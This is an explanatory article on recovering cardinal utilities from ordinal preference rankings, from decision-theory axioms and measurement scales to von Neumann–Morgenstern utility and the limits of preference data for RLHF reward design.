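# Recovering cardinal utilities from ordinal preference rankings for reward design

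## Rankings, utilities and rewards: the basic ideas

Recovering cardinal utilities from ordinal rankings means turning a record of which outcomes a person prefers into numbers that also show how much better one outcome is than another. The problem comes from economics and from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, preferences and choices fit together. It also matters in artificial intelligence, where engineers often train a system with a reward function, a rule that gives the system numbers to maximise. Those numbers stand for people's wishes, but the people have usually supplied only comparisons, such as which of two answers is better. Many sets of numbers fit the same comparisons, and they do not all lead to the same behaviour, so a designer needs a reason for picking one.

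### Preference relations

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how much of a medicine to take. The assistant might give the correct dose (outcome A), send the person to a pharmacist (B), or give a wrong dose (C). The person likes A best and C least.

A preference relation records which of any two options a person judges to be at least as good as the other. The notation A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the person strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the person is indifferent.

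Decision theorists usually require the preference relation to be complete, which means that for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. This condition is easier to meet when the options are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, which a thoughtful person might be unable to rank. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness is automatic, since a person who must choose will choose something. If it is a judgment about which option is better, there can be gaps, and a rater who has to click on one of two answers will leave a complete record whether or not they had a view. Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the gaps can be filled without violating the other conditions.

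The main one of those other conditions is transitivity, which requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The usual defence of it is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and now holds C. They will swap C for B, then B for A, and then pay a little to swap A for C. They end up holding C again with less money, and the cycle can repeat. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues that transitivity can fail because different features can matter in different comparisons, such as speed for one pair of cars, safety for the next, and looks for the third. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes what an option is like for the person, the option's description should include that change, which removes the apparent cycle.

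Whether or not cyclic preferences can be rational, no numbers can represent them, because A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's. If there are finitely many options and the relation is complete and transitive, numbers that match the order always exist. One way to construct them is to assign each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. For A ≻ B ≻ C, this gives 3, 2 and 1. These numbers are an ordinal utility, which represents only the order, so 100, 2 and 1 would work equally well.

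### Ordinal and interval scales

The distinction between numbers that show only order and numbers that show more applies to measurement in general. A committee of the British Association spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured, and ended in disagreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, traced the disagreement to the meaning of "measurement" and proposed classifying scales by how one can transform their numbers without changing the scale's structure.

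An ordinal scale records only order, so any increasing transformation of its values preserves all the information. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but the size of the difference between two numbers has no meaning. Squaring every value would keep the minerals in the same order.

Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is an interval scale, meaning that equal steps on it stand for equal differences. The only changes that preserve the scale's information are those that choose a new zero and a new unit by replacing x with ax + b, where a is greater than 0. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. For example, 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, so two equal steps of 10 degrees become two equal steps of 18. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as 10, since 68 is not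 twice 50. But a rise in temperature that is twice another in Celsius is also twice the other in Fahrenheit, because ratios of differences do not depend on the zero or the unit, though squaring the readings would change them.

A cardinal utility is measured on an interval scale, so it shows how the gaps between outcomes compare. Because the scale has no natural zero, it cannot show whether an outcome is good in an absolute sense.

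Stevens concluded that medians are safe on an ordinal scale, because the item in the middle of a list stays in the middle under any change that keeps the order. An item at the mean may not stay at the mean under such a change, so averages require an interval scale. Stevens did not want to ban averaging ordinal data, since it had often led to useful results in his field, but he warned that the average is wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. A ranking alone does not show how unequal they are.

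### One ranking, two scales, two decisions

Averages come in as soon as outcomes are uncertain. A lottery, in decision theory, is any probability distribution over outcomes, whether or not anyone has sold tickets. If the assistant guesses at the dose and is right half the time, the guess is a lottery with a 0.5 chance of A and a 0.5 chance of C. The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

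EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C fits both of the following scales. The first gives (A, B, C) the numbers (1, 0.9, 0), and the second (1, 0.1, 0). An agent that maximises expected utility has to choose between B for certain and a fair coin flip between A and C.

| | Utility of B | Expected utility of the flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (1, 0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | B |
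| Scale (1, 0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | the flip |

So one assistant sends the person to the pharmacist and the other guesses. Both have the person's ranking exactly right.

The disagreement is entirely about B's utility, which we can call b. With A's utility still at 1 and C's at 0, a guess that is right with probability p has expected utility p, so the agent prefers the pharmacist whenever b is greater than p. We know from the ranking only that b is between 0 and 1.

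Changing a scale's zero and unit, however, does not affect the choice between B and the flip. Multiplying the first scale by 50 and adding 10 gives (60, 55, 10), so the flip is worth 35, still less than B's 55. No change of this kind, ax + b, can turn the first scale into the second, because keeping 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 requires a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves 0.9 unchanged. The two scales are ordinally the same but cardinally different, since the step from C up to B is nine times the step from B up to A on the first scale and one ninth of it on the second.

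The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example of this problem. One gamble offers an even chance of outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, which average 3. A second offers an even chance of outcomes with ordinal utilities 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble then has the higher average, 5.

The same difficulty arises without chance. Suppose the assistant serves two people, and its designers must choose between a version that sends both to the pharmacist and a version that gives one the right dose and the other a wrong one. If they add up utilities, the first version scores 1.8 against the second's 1 on the first scale, but only 0.2 against 1 on the second scale. Anyone who trains one system for many tasks faces trade-offs of this kind. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) make the same point about language models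 in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Their example sets a dangerous medical error on one prompt against better style on others, and a record of comparisons counts each improvement as one win.

### From preferences to rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that selects the agent's actions. For a robot cleaner, one policy is "If the battery is low, go to the charger; otherwise, clean the floor." A history, or trajectory, is the sequence of observations and actions the agent has gone through, such as seeing dust, moving forward, knocking over a vase and turning back. A reward function gives the agent numbers along the way, and designers train the agent to maximise the expected total of these numbers. For example, the robot might gain 1 point for each patch of floor it cleans and lose 20 for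 breaking a vase.

The ranking alone doesn't determine the 20-point penalty for breaking the vase. Nearly everyone would rank a clean floor with an intact vase first, a dusty floor with an intact vase second, and a clean floor with a broken vase last. But whether the robot should accept a one percent risk of breaking the vase to clean one more patch depends on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 20 points, the expected loss is 0.2 points, which is less than the patch is worth, so the robot should clean it. With a penalty of 200, the expected loss is 2 points, which is more than the patch is worth, so the robot should leave it dusty.

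With language models, designers seldom write the reward function by hand. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes as follows. An annotator reads a prompt and two possible responses and marks the better one. Engineers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They fit it so that a larger gap between two responses' numbers corresponds to a higher probability that an annotator picks the higher-scoring one, usually using the Bradley–Terry model to relate the gap to the probability. They then train the policy to produce responses with high expected reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The reward model therefore gives each response a number, even though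 annotators only have to compare responses.

The policy nevertheless depends on how far apart the rewards are. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly rewards change the probabilities. With β = 10 and rewards of (1, 0.9, 0) for the three medical answers, training multiplies the odds of the correct-dose answer against the pharmacist answer by about 2.7. With rewards of (1, 0.1, 0), it multiplies them by about 8,100. Small errors in a fitted reward can therefore cause large differences in what a model writes.

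### How economists came to distrust the numbers, and to use them again

Economists debated whether utility could be measured long before language models existed. Alfred Marshall, Léon Walras and Francis Edgeworth all treated it as a quantity that was measurable in principle, given enough facts. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto replaced this quantity with a scale of preferences. Hicks and Allen (1934) rebuilt the theory of consumer demand around his idea in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*.

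They argue that a utility function determines which of any two baskets of goods a person prefers, but that the function cannot be recovered from the preferences, because any index that rises as the person moves to a better position fits equally well. Successive positions might be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and we could not tell which series is right from anything the person does in the market. The steps are all equal in the first series and grow from 3 to 9 in the second, so any claim about the size of a step depends on the choice of series and has no basis in the person's behaviour.

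Hicks and Allen showed that a theory of demand does not need amounts of utility. They replaced marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good, with the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good would just make up for the loss of a small unit of another. That rate depends only on which baskets the person finds equally good, and a buyer is in equilibrium when it equals the ratio of the two prices. Hicks and Allen also named the theory of risk as a promising field for the ordinal approach, but they were too hopeful. As the coin flip shows, an ordering of outcomes is not enough when there is risk.

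The historian of economics Moscati (2013), in *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis, 1909-1944*, argues that the present notion of cardinal utility, a utility fixed except for its zero and unit, took shape during the ordinal revolution itself. He rejects the simpler account in which cardinal utility went out in the 1930s and came back in 1944 with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games. Older writers had believed in a measurable quantity, whereas the present notion, which economists did not at first call "cardinal", grew out of Pareto's question of whether a person can rank transitions between options as well as the options themselves. Someone who can tell that the improvement from C to B is larger than the improvement from B to A has supplied more than a ranking, and has ruled out utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C. Moscati's earlier working paper, *How cardinal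 utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, places the decisive years of that debate between 1934 and 1938, when the ordinal approach was gaining ground.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern added a way to infer the gaps between utilities from choices under risk, without asking anyone to compare the gaps directly. Frank Ramsey had made a similar suggestion in 1926. If a person finds B exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.9 chance of A and a 0.1 chance of C, then B belongs at 0.9 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which such answers fit together into one utility function.

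Choices between lotteries are one source of the information that a ranking lacks. Inconsistency can be another. People do not always choose the same way when they face the same comparison repeatedly, and researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the size of the gap between two options from how often people choose each one. Researchers can also ask how strong a preference is, as Whitfill and Slocum did when they had annotators put a price on the improvement from one response to another. Groups pose a separate problem that measuring each person's preferences better does not by itself solve. A majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A, in which case the group has no ranking for utilities to represent.

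## What a ranking alone can decide

A representation theorem shows that if preferences meet certain conditions, numbers of a certain form can describe them. In the least demanding theorems, the numbers only have to preserve the order of the preferences. For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity are enough, because one can number the options from worst to best.

Real answers often violate transitivity, though, and no utility function can match all the answers of someone who violates it. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, report on a questionnaire of 36 questions, each comparing two of nine holiday packages. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered, and only 15% of them never violated transitivity. The median respondent did so in 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter of the respondents violated it in one set where two of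 the three packages were the same holiday with the features listed in a different order.

### Infinite sets and lexicographic preferences

Every complete and transitive preference relation on a countable set has a utility function. A set is countable if its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The possible written answers to a question, of any finite length, form such a set, even though there are infinitely many of them. The utility function can be built by going through the list in order and giving each answer a number between −1 and 1. The first answer gets 0. Each later answer gets the same number as any earlier answer it ties with. If it ties with none, it gets a number between those of the earlier answers ranked below it and those of the earlier answers ranked above it. Such a number always exists, because only finitely many answers came before and there is another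 number between any two numbers. This construction works even if there is no worst answer to start numbering from.

On larger sets, a preference must meet a further condition for a utility to represent it. Suppose a designer scores an assistant's behaviour for safety and helpfulness, each with any real number from 0 to 1, and gives safety absolute priority, so helpfulness only breaks ties. This preference is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way. It is complete and transitive, but no real-valued utility represents it.

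To see why, suppose that a utility u did represent this ranking. At any safety level s, the designer prefers (s, 1) to (s, 0), so there is an interval of numbers between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). Every behaviour at a higher safety level beats every behaviour at a lower one, so the intervals for different safety levels cannot overlap, and each contains a different fraction. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 0 and 1. This is impossible because fractions are countable and those real numbers are not, so u cannot exist.

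Requiring the preference relation to be continuous rules this case out. A preference relation is continuous if, whenever A ≻ B, every option close enough to A is also better than every option close enough to B. The designer's preference is not continuous, because behaviour (0.5, 1) beats (0.5, 0), but lowering the first one's safety score by any amount reverses the order. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that when the options are points in ordinary space, such as baskets of goods, every complete, transitive and continuous preference relation has a continuous utility function. The proof uses a countable set of options that separates all the others in rank. It assigns utilities to that set by the countable construction, then fills in utilities for the remaining options between them.

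Several numbers per option can still represent a lexicographic preference. In *The Foundations of Utility*, Chipman (1960) showed that vectors of real numbers, compared like words in a dictionary, can represent any ordering of any set of options. A reward function that returns a single number cannot represent every ordering.

A utility function can represent a preference ranking when the options are finite. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a cinema with 40 rows and 50 columns, where a visitor prefers seats farther back and, within a row, seats farther left. They number the seats from 1 for the worst to 2,000 for the best, which amounts to the formula 50 × (row − 1) + (51 − column). Each row is worth 50 points, just enough to outweigh any difference in column.

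The priority is no longer absolute when outcomes are uncertain. The rightmost seat in row 20 has utility 951. A gamble with a 99% chance of the leftmost seat in row 20 and a 1% chance of the leftmost seat in row 19 has expected utility 999.5. An agent maximising expected utility therefore accepts a small risk of a worse row to get a seat further left. Making each row worth more points reduces the risk it will accept but does not eliminate it.

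### Which gambles a ranking settles

Two utilities represent the same ranking exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. If u and v both represent the ranking, options with equal u also have equal v, and options with higher u have higher v, so v is a strictly increasing function of u. Requiring continuity does not narrow the choice much, because a continuous increasing transformation of a continuous utility is also continuous.

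A ranking of outcomes therefore settles a choice between lotteries only when all of these scales agree on it. For finitely many outcomes there is an exact test. Number the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. The expected utility of a lottery is then

EU = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × Pr(x₂ or better) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) × Pr(xₙ)

The formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the utility gained at each step up the ranking, weighted by the probability of reaching at least that step. The ranking establishes that every gain is positive, but not how large it is.

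One lottery stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching each level or better is at least as high, and is higher for at least one level. Every term in its expected utility sum is then at least as large, and at least one is larger, so it has higher expected utility on every compatible scale. If the first lottery instead has a lower chance of reaching some level or better, a scale with a very large step up to that level and tiny steps elsewhere gives the second lottery higher expected utility. So one lottery has higher expected utility on every compatible scale if and only if it stochastically dominates the other.

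In the medical example, suppose one assistant gives the right dose half the time and sends people to the pharmacist the other half. It dominates an assistant that gives the right dose half the time and a wrong dose the other half, because both are equally likely to give the right dose but only the second ever does worse than sending people to the pharmacist. We can choose between them without knowing how good the pharmacist is. If a third assistant always sends people to the pharmacist, neither it nor the second dominates the other, since the third never gives a wrong dose but also never gives the right one. Similarly, if a change makes an assistant bolder, so that it gives more right doses and more wrong ones, neither version dominates the other.

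### Why training needs more than the order

A ranking is sufficient when an agent can get the best available outcome for certain. Under any utilities consistent with the ranking, that outcome is better than a lottery that might end in something worse. If engineers could set a language model's answer to each prompt separately and without restriction, they would only need to know the best answer to each prompt, which they could learn from comparisons.

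RLHF does not give them this freedom, because it penalises departure from a base policy. Take one prompt with two responses that the base policy gives equally often. Let g be the gap between their rewards, and p the probability that the trained policy gives the better one. With a penalty weight of 1, training maximises

p × g − [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows as p moves away. At the maximum, a small increase in p gains as much reward as it costs in penalty, which gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = g, or

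p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it determines which way training moves the policy but not how far. Both probabilities approach 100% only as the penalty weight shrinks towards zero, where the ranking is again enough to determine the policy.

Across many prompts, the gaps also determine where the policy changes most. The divergence is about 0.11 on the prompt with a gap of 1 and 0.50 on the prompt with a gap of 3, about four and a half times as large. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a penalty is equivalent to a limit on how far the whole policy may move. Under such a limit, more change on one prompt leaves less for the others.

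### Identical data, different best models

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can make these trade-offs reliably from comparisons alone. They assume that a developer's preference over whole language models is complete, transitive and continuous. They also assume independence, which roughly means that mixing two models with the same third one does not change which is better. A training algorithm receives a set of feasible models and a set of comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and returns one of the models. They prove that no algorithm returns the developer's most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set.

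The proof needs only two feasible models and two prompts, one about medicine and one about style. Model 1 gives the better answer to the medical prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to the style prompt. Consider two possible developers:

| | Gain from the better medical answer | Gain from the better style answer | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 3 | 1 | Model 1, by 2 |
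| Second developer | 1 | 3 | Model 2, by 2 |

The developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical no matter how many an algorithm collects. The algorithm must therefore return the same model for both developers, but model 1 fails the second developer and model 2 fails the first.

The two preferences in the proof agree within each prompt on both the order of responses and every lottery over them. They differ only in how much weight each prompt gets. So the theorem would still hold even if annotators chose between gambles on the answers to one prompt, because those choices don't determine how much a reward difference on one prompt counts against a difference on another. Whitfill and Slocum show that the developer's preference over models takes the form of a sum of the expected rewards on all prompts. Two reward functions represent the same preference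 exactly when one equals a times the other plus b(x), where the positive constant a rescales the reward by the same factor on every prompt and b(x) can shift its zero differently for each prompt x.

This doesn't depend on disagreement between people, since there is only one developer. The theorem also doesn't establish how bad the wrong choice is, and it could be only slightly worse than the right one.

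### Queries as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, measure the loss from having only rankings with distortion, a concept from voting theory. A voting rule usually uses only the voters' rankings, although each voter gains some amount of utility from each candidate. The rule's distortion is the highest possible total utility divided by the total it achieves, in the worst case consistent with the rankings. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best candidate, and a distortion of 10 means it sometimes achieves only a tenth of the possible utility.

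Zhao and colleagues treat each query to a language model as a voter. The candidates are m circuits, which are ways of turning a query into a response that the model learned in pretraining, such as answering directly or checking each step. The model first maps a query to an internal representation, then uses that representation to pick a circuit, possibly at random. Post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, can change both steps, and therefore which queries go to which circuits, but it cannot create circuits. Post-training receives perfect comparisons of every pair of circuits on every query.

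Their first example has three queries, three circuits, and a model that cannot tell the queries apart, so one circuit has to answer all of them. The following utilities fit the example:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Borda count | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The Borda count gives a circuit 2 points for each query on which it ranks first and 1 point for each on which it ranks second. Earlier work found that standard RLHF picks the same winner as this rule, so in the example RLHF picks A. Circuit C is not the best on any query, but it is nearly the best on all of them and has the highest total utility.

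Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem. If C's utility were 0.1 on every query, all three rankings would stay the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. The problem also depends on the model being unable to tell the queries apart. Using only the rankings, a model that recognised query 3 could choose B for it and A for the others, for a total of 3.

### How large the loss can be

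The main theorem of Zhao and colleagues extends this to any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from rankings. For each such pair, some set of utilities makes the distortion at least a fixed constant times √m. This holds even if the utilities of all the circuits add up to 1 on every query, which prevents a query from mattering more merely because its utilities are larger.

Suppose a model has 100 circuits and cannot distinguish between queries, which are divided into ten equal groups. Circuit 1 ranks first for group 1, circuit 2 ranks first for group 2, and so on, with the remaining circuits in the same fixed order for every group. The algorithm uses these rankings to assign each circuit a probability. The probabilities of the ten top-ranked circuits sum to at most 1, so at least one of those circuits has a probability of no more than 0.1.

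This neglect does the most harm when the group that likes the neglected circuit best has utility 1 for it and almost 0 for the others. In the other nine groups, every circuit has a utility of about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. Always using the neglected circuit would give an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The algorithm's policy gets at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, so the best policy does almost six times as well. With m circuits and √m groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of about √m / 2.

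A real model can distinguish many queries and send them to different circuits. Zhao and colleagues therefore assign queries to groups at random. If there are far more queries than the model can separate, some assignment gives every group a similar share of each internal representation, however training leads the model to represent the queries. They can then repeat the argument for each representation separately. The bound weakens as the number of distinct representations approaches the number of queries, because the model can then use the best circuit for each query.

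### What noisy choices leave out

These results assume that a labeller always picks the better response. Inconsistent choices can carry information about the size of the gap, but Zhao and colleagues show that this may not help. They use a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a labeller picks response i over response j with probability

uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ)

With this kind of noise the distortion can still be of order m, apart from logarithmic factors in the full statement of the theorem.

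Rankings don't reveal the scale of the utilities for each query. Suppose two responses to one query have utilities 0.9 and 0.1, and two responses to another have utilities 0.009 and 0.001. Labellers pick the better response 90% of the time in both cases, since the formula for choice probability depends only on the ratio of the two utilities. But choosing correctly gains 0.8 on the first query and only 0.008 on the second. Even unlimited data would reveal only the ratios within each query, not how much one query matters relative to another.

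The proof uses this freedom directly. In an example with 100 circuits and a model that again cannot distinguish between queries, the queries fall into 100 equal groups, each with a different circuit that is preferred almost every time. The trained policy gives at least one of these circuits a probability of at most 0.01. That circuit's group can have a top utility of 1, and every other group a top utility close to 0, without changing any choice frequencies. Always using that circuit then earns about 0.01 on average, while the trained policy earns about 0.0001, a ratio of 100. The bound is larger than √m because this theorem lets some queries have much higher utilities than others, which the √m theorem does not need. The larger bound does not mean that noisy comparisons are worse than perfect ones.

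RLHF usually replaces each utility u in the formula with exp(u). The frequency then depends on the difference between the utilities, so a 90% preference means a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, on every query. This supplies the common unit that Whitfill and Slocum's reward needs, and earlier papers had shown that comparisons can identify the best policy under this assumption. We cannot tell from the choices which form is right, because utilities u in the original formula and ln u in the exponential one predict the same frequencies. The common unit comes from the assumption about noise, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise tracks strength of preference in tasks that require reasoning.

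### From worst cases to ordinary training

A lower bound on distortion limits what an algorithm can guarantee, but it does not predict the loss in a typical training run, because the proofs choose the utilities after fixing what the algorithm will do. There is no reason to expect real utilities to be so unfavourable. The number of circuits, m, is also hard to determine in a real network, because a circuit here is an idealised way of answering and nobody has counted them. Zhao and colleagues cite growing evidence that post-training mainly strengthens abilities a model already has, but acknowledge that the mechanism is still under debate.

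Comparing two models shows when counting wins goes wrong. Suppose model 1 gives the better response on 60% of prompts and model 2 on 40%. Model 1's advantage in total utility is proportional to

0.6 × (its average gain when it wins) − 0.4 × (model 2's average gain when it wins)

Counting wins picks the wrong model only if model 2's average gain per win is more than 1.5 times model 1's. If the stakes are similar across prompts, or unrelated to which model does better, a ranking will usually be good enough. Counting is most likely to pick the wrong model when one model wins often on prompts where little is at stake and the other wins rarely but on prompts where much is, for example when one has better style and the other gives correct medical answers.

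Whitfill and Slocum have some evidence on both points. They followed 100 held-out comparisons through a training run with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start, so the run did trade off some prompts against others. In another experiment, labellers judged two policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which policy was better overall. Order alone was usually enough in this small setting. DPO, which uses only the order of the responses, favoured a policy the labeller liked at least as much in 83% of 401 cases, while a version that also used strength of preference did so in 90%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, DPO was right only a third of the time.

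Zhao and colleagues argue that the losses are likely to be large in reasoning. They think backtracking, where a model stops to recheck its work, resembles circuit C because it helps a great deal on some problems and is a small nuisance on the rest, where the model was right the first time. They generated pairs of correct answers to mathematics and logic problems, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them in place of a human labeller. It preferred the answer without backtracking in 52% to 94% of cases, depending on the problems and the instructions. The range was 56% to 78% when they compared the shortest answer of each kind to reduce the effect of length.

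This supports half of the argument. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the experiment left out problems where backtracking corrects a wrong answer. Labellers would presumably prefer backtracking on those problems. Whether comparisons undervalue backtracking overall depends on how common such problems are and how much a correct answer is worth. The experiment measured neither, and it did not include training a model on the collected preferences.

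Gölz et al. (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study distortion with the raters as voters, so the loss comes from disagreement between people. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the loss arises even with a single consistent labeller.

Zhao and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the distortion. One is to have labellers call a pair a tie unless one response is much better, so that each recorded win represents a large gap. This suits tasks where answers mostly either succeed or fail, but it loses information about anything in between. The other is to collect a small amount of numerical feedback alongside the rankings. They cite a theorem by Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues, who studied ordinary elections in which voters can also be asked directly about their utilities. If the number of questions per voter grows only with the square of log m, where m is the number of candidates, a voting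 rule can keep the distortion below a fixed constant for any m. The total number of questions still grows with the number of voters, which for a language model means the number of queries. The theorem assumes the answers are accurate, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to get people to give numbers that reflect their true utilities.

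## Utilities from choices between lotteries

Choices between lotteries can show how far apart outcomes are in utility, which a ranking of the outcomes does not show. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out how in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and added a full proof to the second edition in 1947.

### The four axioms

Their theorem is about a preference relation over lotteries, where a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. The preferences must meet four conditions, called axioms. The examples below reuse the medical outcomes: the right dose (A), a referral to a pharmacist (B) and a wrong dose (C). A "guess" is a gamble between A and C.

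Completeness is a stronger requirement for lotteries than for outcomes alone. The person must be able to compare the pharmacist with a guess that is right 93% of the time, and with one that is right 94% of the time.

Transitivity works as before. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who seems to violate it. Maurice would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

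Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which one a person prefers. Suppose someone prefers assistant A to assistant B when their connection works. If the connection fails 30% of the time, leaving them with no answer from either assistant, they should still prefer A, because the failures are the same for both.

Continuity requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. A person satisfies this if they think going to the pharmacist is better than a coin flip but worse than a guess that is right 99.9% of the time. Someone who rejects every guess with any chance of a wrong dose violates it, as does a designer who gives safety absolute priority over helpfulness. Few people follow such a rule consistently, since the trip to the pharmacist also carries a small risk of a serious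 accident.

Some versions of the theorem, including the textbook's, add an axiom that only the final probabilities matter. For example, a coin flip whose prize is a second coin flip for £10 must be exactly as good as a 25% chance of £10. The axiom holds automatically if we define lotteries as probability distributions over outcomes.

### Building the scale

We set the utility of the worst outcome, C, to 0 and that of the best outcome, A, to 1. To find the utility of B, we ask the person to choose between the pharmacist (B) and a guess that is right (A) with probability p and wrong (C) otherwise. We vary p until the person is indifferent, and that value of p is B's utility.

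Suppose the person prefers the pharmacist to a guess that is right 50%, 75% or 87.5% of the time, but prefers the guess when it is right 93.75% of the time. B's utility is then between 0.875 and 0.9375. Each further question halves this interval, so seven questions in all narrow it to less than 0.01. Continuity guarantees a point where the person switches. Independence guarantees that there is only one, because raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 replaces a wrong dose with the right one in a tenth of cases and changes nothing else.

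Every answer in this procedure is ordinal, since the person says only that one option is better than another. The extra information comes from having more options to compare. Ranking only A, B and C leaves B's utility anywhere between 0 and 1, but adding all the lotteries between A and C to the ranking narrows it to one value.

The same method works for outcomes beyond the two ends of the scale. Suppose the designers later add a dangerous overdose (D), which is worse than C. They look for the probability q at which an ordinary wrong dose for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance q of A and a chance 1 − q of D. Since C has utility 0,

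0 = q × 1 + (1 − q) × u(D)

If the person is indifferent at q = 0.9, then u(D) = −9. The utilities of the other outcomes stay where they were.

### Why expected utility represents the preferences

Suppose the person is indifferent between the pharmacist and a guess that is right 90% of the time, so u(B) = 0.9. Now take a lottery with a 20% chance of A, a 50% chance of B and a 30% chance of C. By independence, replacing B with the 90% guess makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The new lottery can only end in A or C, and its chance of A is

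0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

This is also the expected utility of the original lottery. The same replacement turns any lottery over the three outcomes into a guess whose chance of being right equals the lottery's expected utility. A guess with a higher chance of being right is always better, so the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The same argument works with more outcomes but takes more replacements.

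This also shows how much freedom is left in the numbers. Suppose another function v ranks lotteries correctly by expected value. The person is indifferent between B and the 90% guess, so v must satisfy

v(B) = 0.9 × v(A) + 0.1 × v(C) = v(C) + 0.9 × (v(A) − v(C))

The same holds for every other outcome, with its own utility in place of 0.9. So v = au + b, where a is v(A) − v(C) and b is v(C). Since A is better than C, a is positive, and v is a positive affine transformation of u.

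Fixing the zero and unit leaves one utility to measure for three outcomes and 998 for a thousand. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong, notes that one number per outcome is enough to determine the preference between any two of uncountably many lotteries.

### Testing whether two gaps are equal

A single choice between coin flips can compare two gaps directly. Offer the person a flip between A and D, or a flip between B and C. The flip between A and D is better when

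½u(A) + ½u(D) > ½u(B) + ½u(C)

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D)

So the person chooses the flip between A and D if the gap from B up to A is larger than the gap from D up to C, and the flip between B and C if it is smaller. If they are indifferent, the two gaps are equal. In the medical example, the flip between A and D has an expected utility of −4 and the flip between B and C has 0.45, so the person chooses the second, because avoiding an overdose matters far more to them than getting the dose from the assistant instead of the pharmacist.

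Frank Ramsey had built a utility scale from even gambles of this kind in 1926, without assuming that the person knows any probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that his method starts with a proposition the person doesn't care about, such as that the number of stars is even. Suppose they prefer a to b, but are indifferent between "a if the number is even, b if it is odd" and "b if it is even, a if it is odd". Then they must think both possibilities equally likely, so the proposition can serve as a fair coin.

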